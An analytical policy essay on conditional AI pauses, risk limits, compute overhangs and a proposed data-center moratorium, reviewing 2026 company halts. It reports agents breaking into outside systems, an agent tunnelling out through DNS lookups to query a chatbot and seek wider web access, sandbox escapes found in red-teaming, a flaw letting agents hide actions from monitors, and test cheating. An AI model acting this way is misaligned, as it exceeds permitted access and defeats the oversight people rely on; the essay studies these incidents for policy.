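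Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, because a model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity no matter how little compute was used to train it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Perplexity also has problems, several of which Pachocki lists in Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Written reasoning makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, small gains will correspond to larger increases in ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

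Perplexity measures how capable a model is, so a regulator can use it to decide when developers have to stop, but not when they may continue. That second decision still requires someone to specify how good a monitor must be. A regulator might require the monitor to catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts, which is easy to check, and then find that the model's own attempts look nothing like the planted ones. Milestones divide one large judgment into several smaller ones, but the last, which comes before a model that humans couldn't control if it went wrong, may be nearly as hard as the original.

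### Expert panels

If a test requires judgment, a law can at least specify who makes it. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo, will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. A single piece of evidence could refute any of these claims, which makes assessing them much easier than judging whether a model is "aligned".

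The assessors won't see everything, though. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction only because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. A panel with legal powers could demand more access.

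Greater access would not make the experts agree, and the outcome may depend on a single assessor or on whoever chooses the formula for combining their estimates. Suppose five assessors put the monthly chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 10%. A company with a limit of 1% would have to stop if it used the average (2.2%) but could carry on if it used the median (0.3%).

### Numerical risk limits

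AI Futures Project's example of a risk limit, 1% per company per month, does make the condition clearer. Everyone can see how much risk the government has decided to accept, and the assessors have to give a number they can be asked to defend. They could also check their accuracy on smaller predictions, such as how often the next model will evade its monitor.

The number comes from judgment, however, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how much can depend on a guess. In its scenario, a company's final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows if nobody did any safety research. If the company used all its compute for safety research, it could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need about 17 months to comply. It has at most 30 months before a rival could overtake it. If safety research were half as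 productive, the company would need about 34 months and could not meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

These inputs come from forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. A regulator could adopt a precise limit and learn only later that no company could meet it in time, or that companies had seemed to meet it because the assessors were too optimistic.

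### Making developers prove it

A law can also specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a new model passes every behavior test but recognizes half of them as tests, and its reasoning is hard to read. With this evidence, the next training run would go ahead if a regulator had to prove danger to stop it, but would wait if the developer had to prove safety first. Neither rule requires anyone to measure alignment exactly.

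For irreversible dangers, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has the model, the training records and the money to produce better evidence, and the burden will give it a strong reason to pay for that evidence. OpenAI's proposal applies this rule inside one company, where a run can't continue until its team has made the case for continuing.

A law that assigns the burden of proof would still have to set how much proof is enough. If the standard is near certainty, the opponents are right that the law amounts to a ban until alignment research advances. If a convincing document is enough, companies will get good at writing them. The developer would also choose which experiments to run and which results to show, so an assessor would need the right to run its own tests on the model before accepting the developer's case.

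## Have AI companies kept to safety conditions when they halted work?

AI companies have set safety conditions for themselves, and their conduct is the closest evidence of how a legal safety condition might work. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, but that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. OpenAI has since restarted most of the work it stopped, and it decided for itself when to do so.

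### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as requiring training to stop if scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

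Anthropic's policy set out a conditional halt with all four parts. The trigger was a model approaching a new level before its safeguards were ready. Training and deployment would then stop, and they could resume once the safeguards existed. Anthropic was the judge and could also rewrite the policy.

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that this version replaced the old yes-or-no trigger with more flexible responses. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now relies on a published safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.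 By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some now think that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

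Anthropic can reply that the first policy also committed it to regular updates, so nobody should have expected the text to stay the same. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when competitors are close behind. If the promise lapses then, people who relied on it lose most of what it gave them.

The worry about competition is real, though. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. OpenAI slowed down alone six months later, but only for weeks.

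### What other companies had promised

Anthropic's old policy was one of the stronger ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, including the last version of Anthropic's before the February change. It rated each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two more researchers reviewed the first round of scores.

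Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the strictness of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Stelling and colleagues think a company should commit to pausing if it can't put in place the safeguards that a dangerous capability requires. Most of the policies described pausing development with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and didn't make clear who had the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An outsider reading these policies would struggle to tell when a company should pause, let alone when the pause should end.

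This wording has legal consequences because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety policy. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that wrote only that it "may consider" pausing would be hard to fine for not pausing.

The scores rate companies' documents, and a company can do less or more than its documents say. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to share evaluation results. OpenAI's policy scored only 33%, but the company halted more work in 2026 than the policy's wording suggested it would.

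### OpenAI's halts in August

OpenAI had two reasons to stop. In July, its AI agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Models at that level can hack well-protected systems without human help.

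OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the break-in, the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume once that work met new controls. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer.

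eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that this was narrower than the word "pause" implies. Smaller training runs went on, partly to produce the evidence that OpenAI wanted before it started the big one. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reports that the company shifted resources toward safety.

OpenAI wrote that the halt brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the cost of the delay. OpenAI will also keep paying for its new monitoring system, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

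OpenAI set different conditions for the two restarts. The two-week halt gave staff time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring to more of the work. For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It gave no figure for how much evidence would be enough.

The largest run restarted on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company first put new safety and security requirements in place. It also reports better alignment results. In one test, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

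That is a big improvement, but the tests were of Astra, and the runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of it. OpenAI therefore had to infer from one model how the next would behave.

OpenAI had also delayed Astra's release. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The evidence about Astra's capabilities had become more worrying over those 25 days, but the release went ahead because the condition concerned the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI added other filters to catch what the model didn't refuse, and restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

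No outside body had to approve any of this. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### Anthropic stops some work too

In mid-August OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have swapped positions. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", which is close to the promise Anthropic had dropped. Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

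Two weeks later, on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Kahn (2026) reported the training pause the next day in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. The likely trigger was a set of break-ins that Anthropic had announced at the end of July, in which its models breached three real organizations during misconfigured cyber evaluations.

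Anthropic stopped some work six months after removing the 2023 promise that might have required it to. This suggests that a serious incident can do more than a written policy to make a company stop work. It also gives reason to doubt that companies would stop before an incident, which was the purpose of the promise.

### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in one of its training runs reached the internet, although OpenAI had meant it to work from an offline copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the incident in detail.

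The agent had to use clues in a blog post to find information about a person. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried to reach other search engines and a public chatbot directly, but the network blocked it. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that computers use to look up web addresses, and used DNS lookups to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question returned the answer "The capital of France is Paris", it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked for ways to get fuller access to the web.

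A monitor raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected it to, which caused confusion about whether someone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, staff took about five times as long as OpenAI's stated limit.

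OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) also reports. Before work could resume, OpenAI required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. These conditions are much clearer than "more evidence of alignment", but the red-teaming condition only required OpenAI to do the tests and set no result that the systems had to achieve.

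OpenAI tested its restricted environments by having teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

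In its summary of the results, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This leaves open whether there was a route that was harder to exploit.

The public heard about the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The two groups had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

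OpenAI also went beyond its two conditions by abandoning the model involved, even though training had already penalized the behavior correctly. Models often misbehave during reinforcement learning, and the training is supposed to penalize them for it, so the incident doesn't prove that the method failed. But OpenAI resumed the rest of its training because it had improved containment and monitoring. It did not claim to have learned how to stop models from looking for ways around these safeguards.

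### A release stopped over alignment

OpenAI's dropped release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company stopping something because of alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra, and in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

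This decision must have been expensive, since OpenAI had paid to train the model and couldn't sell it. It also shows that the first Astra's good results did not carry over to its successor, as OpenAI had needed to infer in August that they would.

Holding back a release is a weaker measure than stopping development, though, because OpenAI still has the model and can learn from it while training the next one. Holding back the release also does little to address the fear that a dangerous model could do harm inside the company.

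### How the conditions worked

OpenAI set and judged the conditions for each of these halts.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Condition for resuming | How long it lasted | What had changed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's cyber capability | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks | Stricter controls on training |
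| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Same | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Until August 28 | New security requirements; better test results for Astra |
| Astra's release | Critical cyber level not ruled out | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce severe risk | 25 days until OpenAI judged it ready | More refusals, more monitoring, restricted access |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Agent reached the internet | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | 11 days | Flaws fixed; tighter network limits |
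| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | None announced | Still held back in November | No public release |

The halts are good evidence that a safety condition can stop valuable work. OpenAI interrupted work on its best models twice in two months while competitors kept going. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, when investors would be watching its release schedule closely. Before 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that any leading company would do this.

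These halts are much weaker evidence that a company would wait for alignment research. The training halts ended within weeks because most of what OpenAI required of itself was security engineering. A rich company can pay engineers to fix a gap in a network filter and then show that they have, much as it can with a data center's cooling system. OpenAI required evidence of alignment only for the largest run, and it never said how much it needed. The GPT-6.1 halt, where alignment was the main problem, had no announced end.

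It made sense to work on containment first, because agents had broken into another company and reached the internet, and better sandboxes reduce that danger whether or not anyone solves alignment. But according to eWeek, Altman told TIME that OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment", so the company knew that security was only part of the problem.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI restarted too early. In August it required network controls that would keep a model off the internet even if any single system were compromised. By late September an agent had got through a gap in the DNS filtering. An outside judge might have missed that gap too, but would probably have helped, since METR and Redwood's review did find weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had not fixed.

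### What a legal cap would change

A company that pauses alone loses ground every day to competitors that don't. Anthropic made this argument for dropping its promise, and it is also a good argument for a law that stops all of them. Such a law would remove much of the competitive pressure, at least within one country, so companies might tolerate a halt of years, though they would volunteer for only a few weeks.

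But companies that pause voluntarily choose when to do so, and they tend to choose restart conditions they expect to meet. A government might set a condition that nobody knows how to meet. In the events of 2026, no developer that wanted to restart had to wait because someone else said no, so we can't tell from them whether a regulator would hold firm against a company losing billions of dollars, or whether the company would sue, lobby for a weaker test, or move its training abroad.

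They do show some of what a regulator would need. The details of the September incident came from OpenAI's own report, so a law would have to require developers to report incidents like it. The law would also have to require notice before a restart, because a large training run can get well under way in three weeks. And the regulator would need inspectors who can check a fix themselves before training resumes.

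## What happens to AI risk when a freeze or cap ends?

Inspectors who check safety fixes are useful only while a law still forbids companies from going ahead. A freeze with an environmental condition may end before the inspectors finish. How much harm that does depends on how much the freeze slowed AI and what researchers learned during it.

### How likely is a freeze to end too early?

As an illustration, suppose a state meets its environmental conditions after exactly 12 months, the upper limit that Governor Hochul's office announced for New York. Suppose also that researchers take 60 months on average to meet a safety condition, and that their chance of success is the same every month, however long they have been trying (an exponential waiting time). The chance that the freeze ends before researchers meet the safety condition is then e^(−12/60), or about 82%.

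The table shows the chance that the freeze ends first under other assumptions.

| Time to meet the environmental conditions | Safety takes 24 months on average | Safety takes 60 months on average | Safety takes 240 months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| 24 months | 37% | 67% | 90% |
| 60 months | 8% | 37% | 78% |

The exact length of the freeze matters less than the assumption about safety research. If the environmental work also takes an exponentially distributed time, averaging 12 months, the 82% chance that the freeze ends first becomes 83%. The assumption about safety research is generous, because it gives researchers a 1.7% chance of finishing in the first month. If the safety test required two years of good results, a one-year freeze would always end first. If instead there were a 20% chance that nobody could ever meet the safety condition, the 82% would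 rise to 85%.

When the freeze ends first, it usually ends far too early for safety. Because the monthly chance of success is constant, a year without success brings researchers no closer to finishing, and they need another 60 months on average. In the other 18% of cases, they finish about halfway through the year, and the freeze continues for about six more months for environmental reasons alone.

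### How much does a freeze delay AI?

A year-long freeze delays AI by much less than a year, since existing data centers keep running. Masley relays Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI by about 5 to 10 hours, which is roughly 0.1% of a year's progress or less.

The estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers anywhere else, which Masley calls "pretty unrealistic". He thinks big AI companies mostly move rather than fight local opposition. The AI Now Institute describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. Companies also kept building in neighboring countries during Singapore's pause. If companies move most of the blocked projects, the delay could be less than 5 hours.

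Masley doesn't say which state Narayanan had in mind, or how he converted missing data centers into missing progress. We get a similar number, a delay of about 9 hours, if we assume that the state would have hosted 1% of the world's new computing power and that losing 1% of new computing power reduces a year's progress by 0.1%. Both inputs are guesses, but the result depends on the choice of state. If the state would have hosted 20% of the new computing power, the same method gives a delay of about a week.

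A national freeze would have a much larger effect because companies couldn't move to the next state. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, even write that "pausing data centers is pausing AI". Masley expects that anything short of a national freeze with strong export controls would do little to slow AI. He says the combination might be good policy, since the export controls would limit China's ability to catch up. Others would object to giving up any of the American lead. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

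Here is another illustrative calculation, this time for a national freeze. Suppose a lab's computing power would have quadrupled over the year but instead doesn't grow at all. Suppose also that quadrupling its computing power would double the speed of its research. At the end of the freeze, the lab would be about 2.9 months behind where it would have been. What happens next depends on how quickly it can build:

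- If its computing power starts quadrupling every year again from the lower level, the lab will be 6.9 months behind a year later.
- If a backlog of projects immediately brings its computing power back to where it would have been, the lab will be only 1.4 months behind a year later.

A real freeze would probably cause less delay than this. Sites already under construction could still open, and companies could put newer chips in old buildings. The delay also depends on how much companies would have built without a freeze, which became less certain in November 2026 when a market crash wiped out about $3 trillion. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect data center growth to slow. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion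 in related revenue. If investors stop paying for new data centers, a freeze will block fewer of them.

The earlier timing assumptions give a rough estimate of how much a delay would help. If dangerous AI would arrive in 36 months without a freeze, researchers would have a 45% chance of meeting the safety condition by then. A three-month delay would raise this chance to 48%, and a one-year delay would raise it to 55%. A ten-hour delay would raise it by about 0.01 percentage points.

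These gains assume that safety research continues during the delay. Koopman and Frazier dispute this, writing that limiting computing power "doesn't buy time for safety". Brookings makes a similar point about the environment. It thinks a freeze works only if people use the time to gather data, increase transparency and work together. If nobody does this work, the same problems will remain when construction resumes.

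### Gan's model of waiting

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models when waiting makes AI safer. The model covers the period from the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder stage until AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Without regulation, this period lasts 18 months in the model and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control.

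The lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed the lab uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

Gan divides the danger into two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from running an existing model, and it adds up month by month because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability the lab adds, however long that takes. If a lab takes twice as long to reach the same capability, it faces the same step hazard but more state hazard. If it pauses, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

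Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a chance of about 11%. The 75% chance at full speed corresponds to an H of 1.386.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion. A month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a year removes about 64%. The knowledge also applies to stronger models that the lab hasn't built yet. More computing power speeds up safety research, with diminishing returns. If the lab moves all its capability research into safety, its safety research gets eleven times the computing power but produces knowledge only 2.16 times as fast.

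### Why a lab that waits can use one eighth of its compute

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 50,000 of them for capability research. It pauses that research for a year while its stock grows to 400,000 chips. To resume at its old pace, it still needs only 50,000 chips, now one eighth of its stock instead of half.

Six months into its original schedule, the lab would have had 200,000 chips and used 100,000 for capability research. Six months after resuming, it has 800,000, so matching that research again takes one eighth of its chips. In what Gan calls a replay, the lab can therefore reach every milestone exactly a year late while leaving seven eighths of its computing power for safety research and customers.

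In the safest plan that Gan examines, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. It then replays its old path and puts all the spare computing power into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. But customers get no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would have received at full speed.

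The replay only works if the lab uses just one eighth of its 400,000 chips for research, either by choice or because a regulator requires it. If the lab goes back to using half, it will have four times as much research computing power as it had at that stage of the original schedule, and in Gan's scenario its research would go twice as fast.

### When a pause helps and when it hurts

In Gan's model, a month's pause helps if that month's safety research removes more future hazard than the lab adds by running its current model for another month. At the start of the period, research at the usual share removes 8.6% (before compounding within the month) of a remaining hazard of 1.386, and waiting adds only 0.002, so the net reduction is about 0.117.

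A pause becomes less useful as the models get stronger. At full speed, about three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so an early pause can reduce nearly all of it. If the lab then resumes its old path, a short pause at the usual safety share stops helping after month 15.9. If the lab moves its capability research into safety during the pause, the cutoff is month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, as one of the AI Futures Project's options would require, the cutoff is month 14.8. In that case the lab still learns from its deployed models, but at half the usual rate.

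By the end of the period, running the strongest model accounts for half of a monthly hazard of 1.20. If the lab keeps running that model, a pause at that point would carry about a 45% chance of catastrophe in its first month. A regulator could avoid much of the danger by also requiring the lab to switch to an older model, but Gan's version of a pause doesn't include that requirement.

Gan also considers the case where safety research produces no useful knowledge. If computing power doesn't grow during the pause, waiting then only adds danger. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to the total hazard, which raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points.

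If computing power does grow in the meantime, the same pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 points, even though nobody learns anything during it. The lab returns with more chips and gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster, so it spends less time running each dangerous model. This cuts the total hazard by 0.201, while waiting adds only 0.0282. If the 12-month pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the faster progress removes, so the pause raises risk.

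The table compares several cases with full speed. All the pauses last 12 months and begin at the start of the period.

| What the lab does | Does it gain safety knowledge? | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | Yes | 75% |
| Pauses, moves capability research into safety, then replays | Yes | 15% |
| Pauses, uses all computing power for safety, then adds all spare computing power to safety during the replay | Yes | 2% |
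| Pauses while computing power grows, then resumes with its usual half | No | About 70% |
| Pauses while computing power stands still | No | About 76% |
| Doesn't pause, but limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power | No | About 80% |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes from safety research. The fourth case doesn't rule out danger from a sudden burst of progress after a pause, because Gan assumes that each step up in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that catching up quickly could raise risk if developers who rush make more mistakes or have less time to notice that a new model is misbehaving.

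### How much of this is evidence?

Gan's scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 18 months, the 75% and the fall to about 40% under a limit on risk. Gan treats that limit as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, then works backward to find how productive safety research would have to be, which gives the 8.3% a month. The model can't show that safety research is that productive, because Gan chose the number to fit the group's judgments.

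Other estimates of the chance of catastrophe are much lower. Gan cites a 25% estimate of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These cover different periods and outcomes, so they don't directly contradict the 75% estimate, but they make it look high.

The best time to pause also depends on whether lessons from weak models apply to strong ones. Suppose half of the safety knowledge becomes useless over the period, while stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Pausing at month 9.2 would leave a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at the beginning. The difference is small, and a regulator who tried to wait for the perfect month could easily wait too long.

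In the model, a pause without useful safety research can raise or lower risk, depending on when it comes and how much computing power the lab has when the pause ends. This result doesn't depend on the model's exact numbers. A freeze that requires only cleaner power doesn't ensure that anyone does the safety research.

### Spare chips and waiting projects

A compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up during a pause and permits unusually fast progress once the pause ends. A training cap can create one because it doesn't stop companies from buying chips. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, the lab will have 64 times as much at the end of a three-year cap as it had at the start. Most of that capacity might be serving customers, but the lab could move it to training if it was willing to lose the revenue.

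According to Gan, the AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement leaves computing power unused, AI could advance very fast once the agreement ends. Raising a cap in steps would help, because companies couldn't use all the new chips for one training run. But a limit on the size of each run may still allow many smaller runs, so a regulator might also need to limit the total computing power used for capability research. The one-eighth share in Gan's replay is a limit of this kind.

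A construction freeze that covers enough places reduces the number of new chips that companies can run. But it can also create a backlog of projects, because developers can still buy land, design buildings and order transformers during the freeze. New York already had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers when its freeze began. When it ends, many of the developers could apply for permits at the same time.

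A backlog is usually released less suddenly than a compute overhang. Chips already running in a data center could start training a larger model within days of a cap ending, while a company with a new permit still has to build the site and connect it to power. If hundreds of developers resume at once, they will also compete for electricians and transformers. The earlier calculation, which assumed an immediate recovery and left the lab only 1.4 months behind, is therefore close to a worst case.

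If chip factories keep running during a national freeze, companies could shorten the wait by putting the new chips into existing buildings or foreign data centers, or by storing them until new sites open. Krueger argues that stopping AI requires targeting the chips themselves. Controls on chip production would reduce both the overhang under a training cap and the stockpile under a construction freeze.

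But fewer chips would also leave less computing power for safety. In Gan's model, a lab that waits a year can do much more safety research because its computing power has quadrupled. If a construction freeze had kept the lab at 100,000 chips, it would still need half of them, 50,000, to follow its old path. It could do extra safety research during the pause but would have no new spare chips for it afterward. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing under any rules, so the good results for the replay apply to a training cap but not to a freeze that works.

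Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk therefore faces a trade-off. A training cap can be written to stay in place until developers show that larger models are safe. If it works as intended, the extra chips are useful during the halt and much less dangerous after it. But if a new government repeals the cap after three years, a lab could have 64 times the computing power and no solution to alignment. To prevent something similar, MIRI's draft treaty would require any country that leaves to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

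If the 12-month and 60-month assumptions are roughly right, a construction freeze will probably end before anyone has solved alignment. Companies would then have fewer chips ready to use than after a failed cap of the same length, and new sites would take time to open. A cap is less likely than a freeze to end too soon, but it could do more damage if it did.

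## Can a construction freeze be tied to AI safety?

A construction freeze would be less likely to end too soon if its release condition covered AI safety as well as power and water. One bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, is meant to do this. Senator Sanders introduced it on March 25, 2026, and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24. On November 17, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

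The bill probably won't become law soon. If President Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats and, by one projection, a little over 250 House seats. The bill's wording still matters because this is the most prominent attempt to tie a construction freeze to AI safety.

### What section 3(b) requires

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building new AI data centers and from upgrading existing ones. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Work may not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop projects already under way. The definition of a data center includes its server racks, so a company probably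 couldn't fill an old building with new racks either. These two rules would make the freeze slow AI more than New York's does.

Section 3(b) sets two conditions for ending the freeze. First, Congress must enact one or more laws that "ensure" eight things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers.
- The public shares the wealth that AI companies generate.
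- New data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills.
- New data centers don't worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each site.
- New data centers get no government subsidies.
- New data centers create union jobs.

Second, one of those laws must expressly end the freeze.

Some of these requirements are very strict if read literally. For example, a data center that draws any power from a gas plant contributes to climate change. But under the bill, Congress rather than an agency would decide whether the new laws are good enough, and it would do so when it wrote the clause ending the freeze.

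Congress could also skip the eight requirements and end the freeze with a law that contains no safeguards, because one Congress can't bind the next. If a law met all eight requirements but left out the termination clause, construction would still be illegal.

Under Section 3(b), the freeze therefore ends when Congress passes a qualifying law, even if alignment research has made no progress. If Congress passed one in March 2028 and the new review agency were due to open in 2029, builders could restart that March, before the agency had hired anyone or reviewed any models. A large site takes a year or more to build, so the agency might be working by the time the first sites opened. But nobody would have had to show that its reviewers could tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

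In their findings, the bill's sponsors quote the Superintelligence Statement, including its requirement of broad scientific consensus, but section 3(b) doesn't include that stricter condition.

### What a review before release would miss

An AI model can do harm before any customer has it, so reviewing it at release works less well than it does for drugs, which don't hurt anyone while they sit in a company's warehouse. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and another agent reached the internet during training. A review at release would have come too late to prevent either incident. A company could also use an unreleased model to automate its own research and build several more generations of models without submitting any of them for review.

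Congress could write a broader law that covers training and internal use, and it would have good reason to, because the stated purpose of the review includes protecting "the future of humanity". But if Congress wanted to restart construction quickly, it could satisfy the wording by requiring only a review of chatbots just before they go on sale.

Even the narrow version would be stricter than current federal practice. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that an executive order Trump signed in June made it voluntary for developers to share models with the government before release. Under section 3(b), the government could refuse, and a company that feared a refusal would have a reason to consider safety while training the model.

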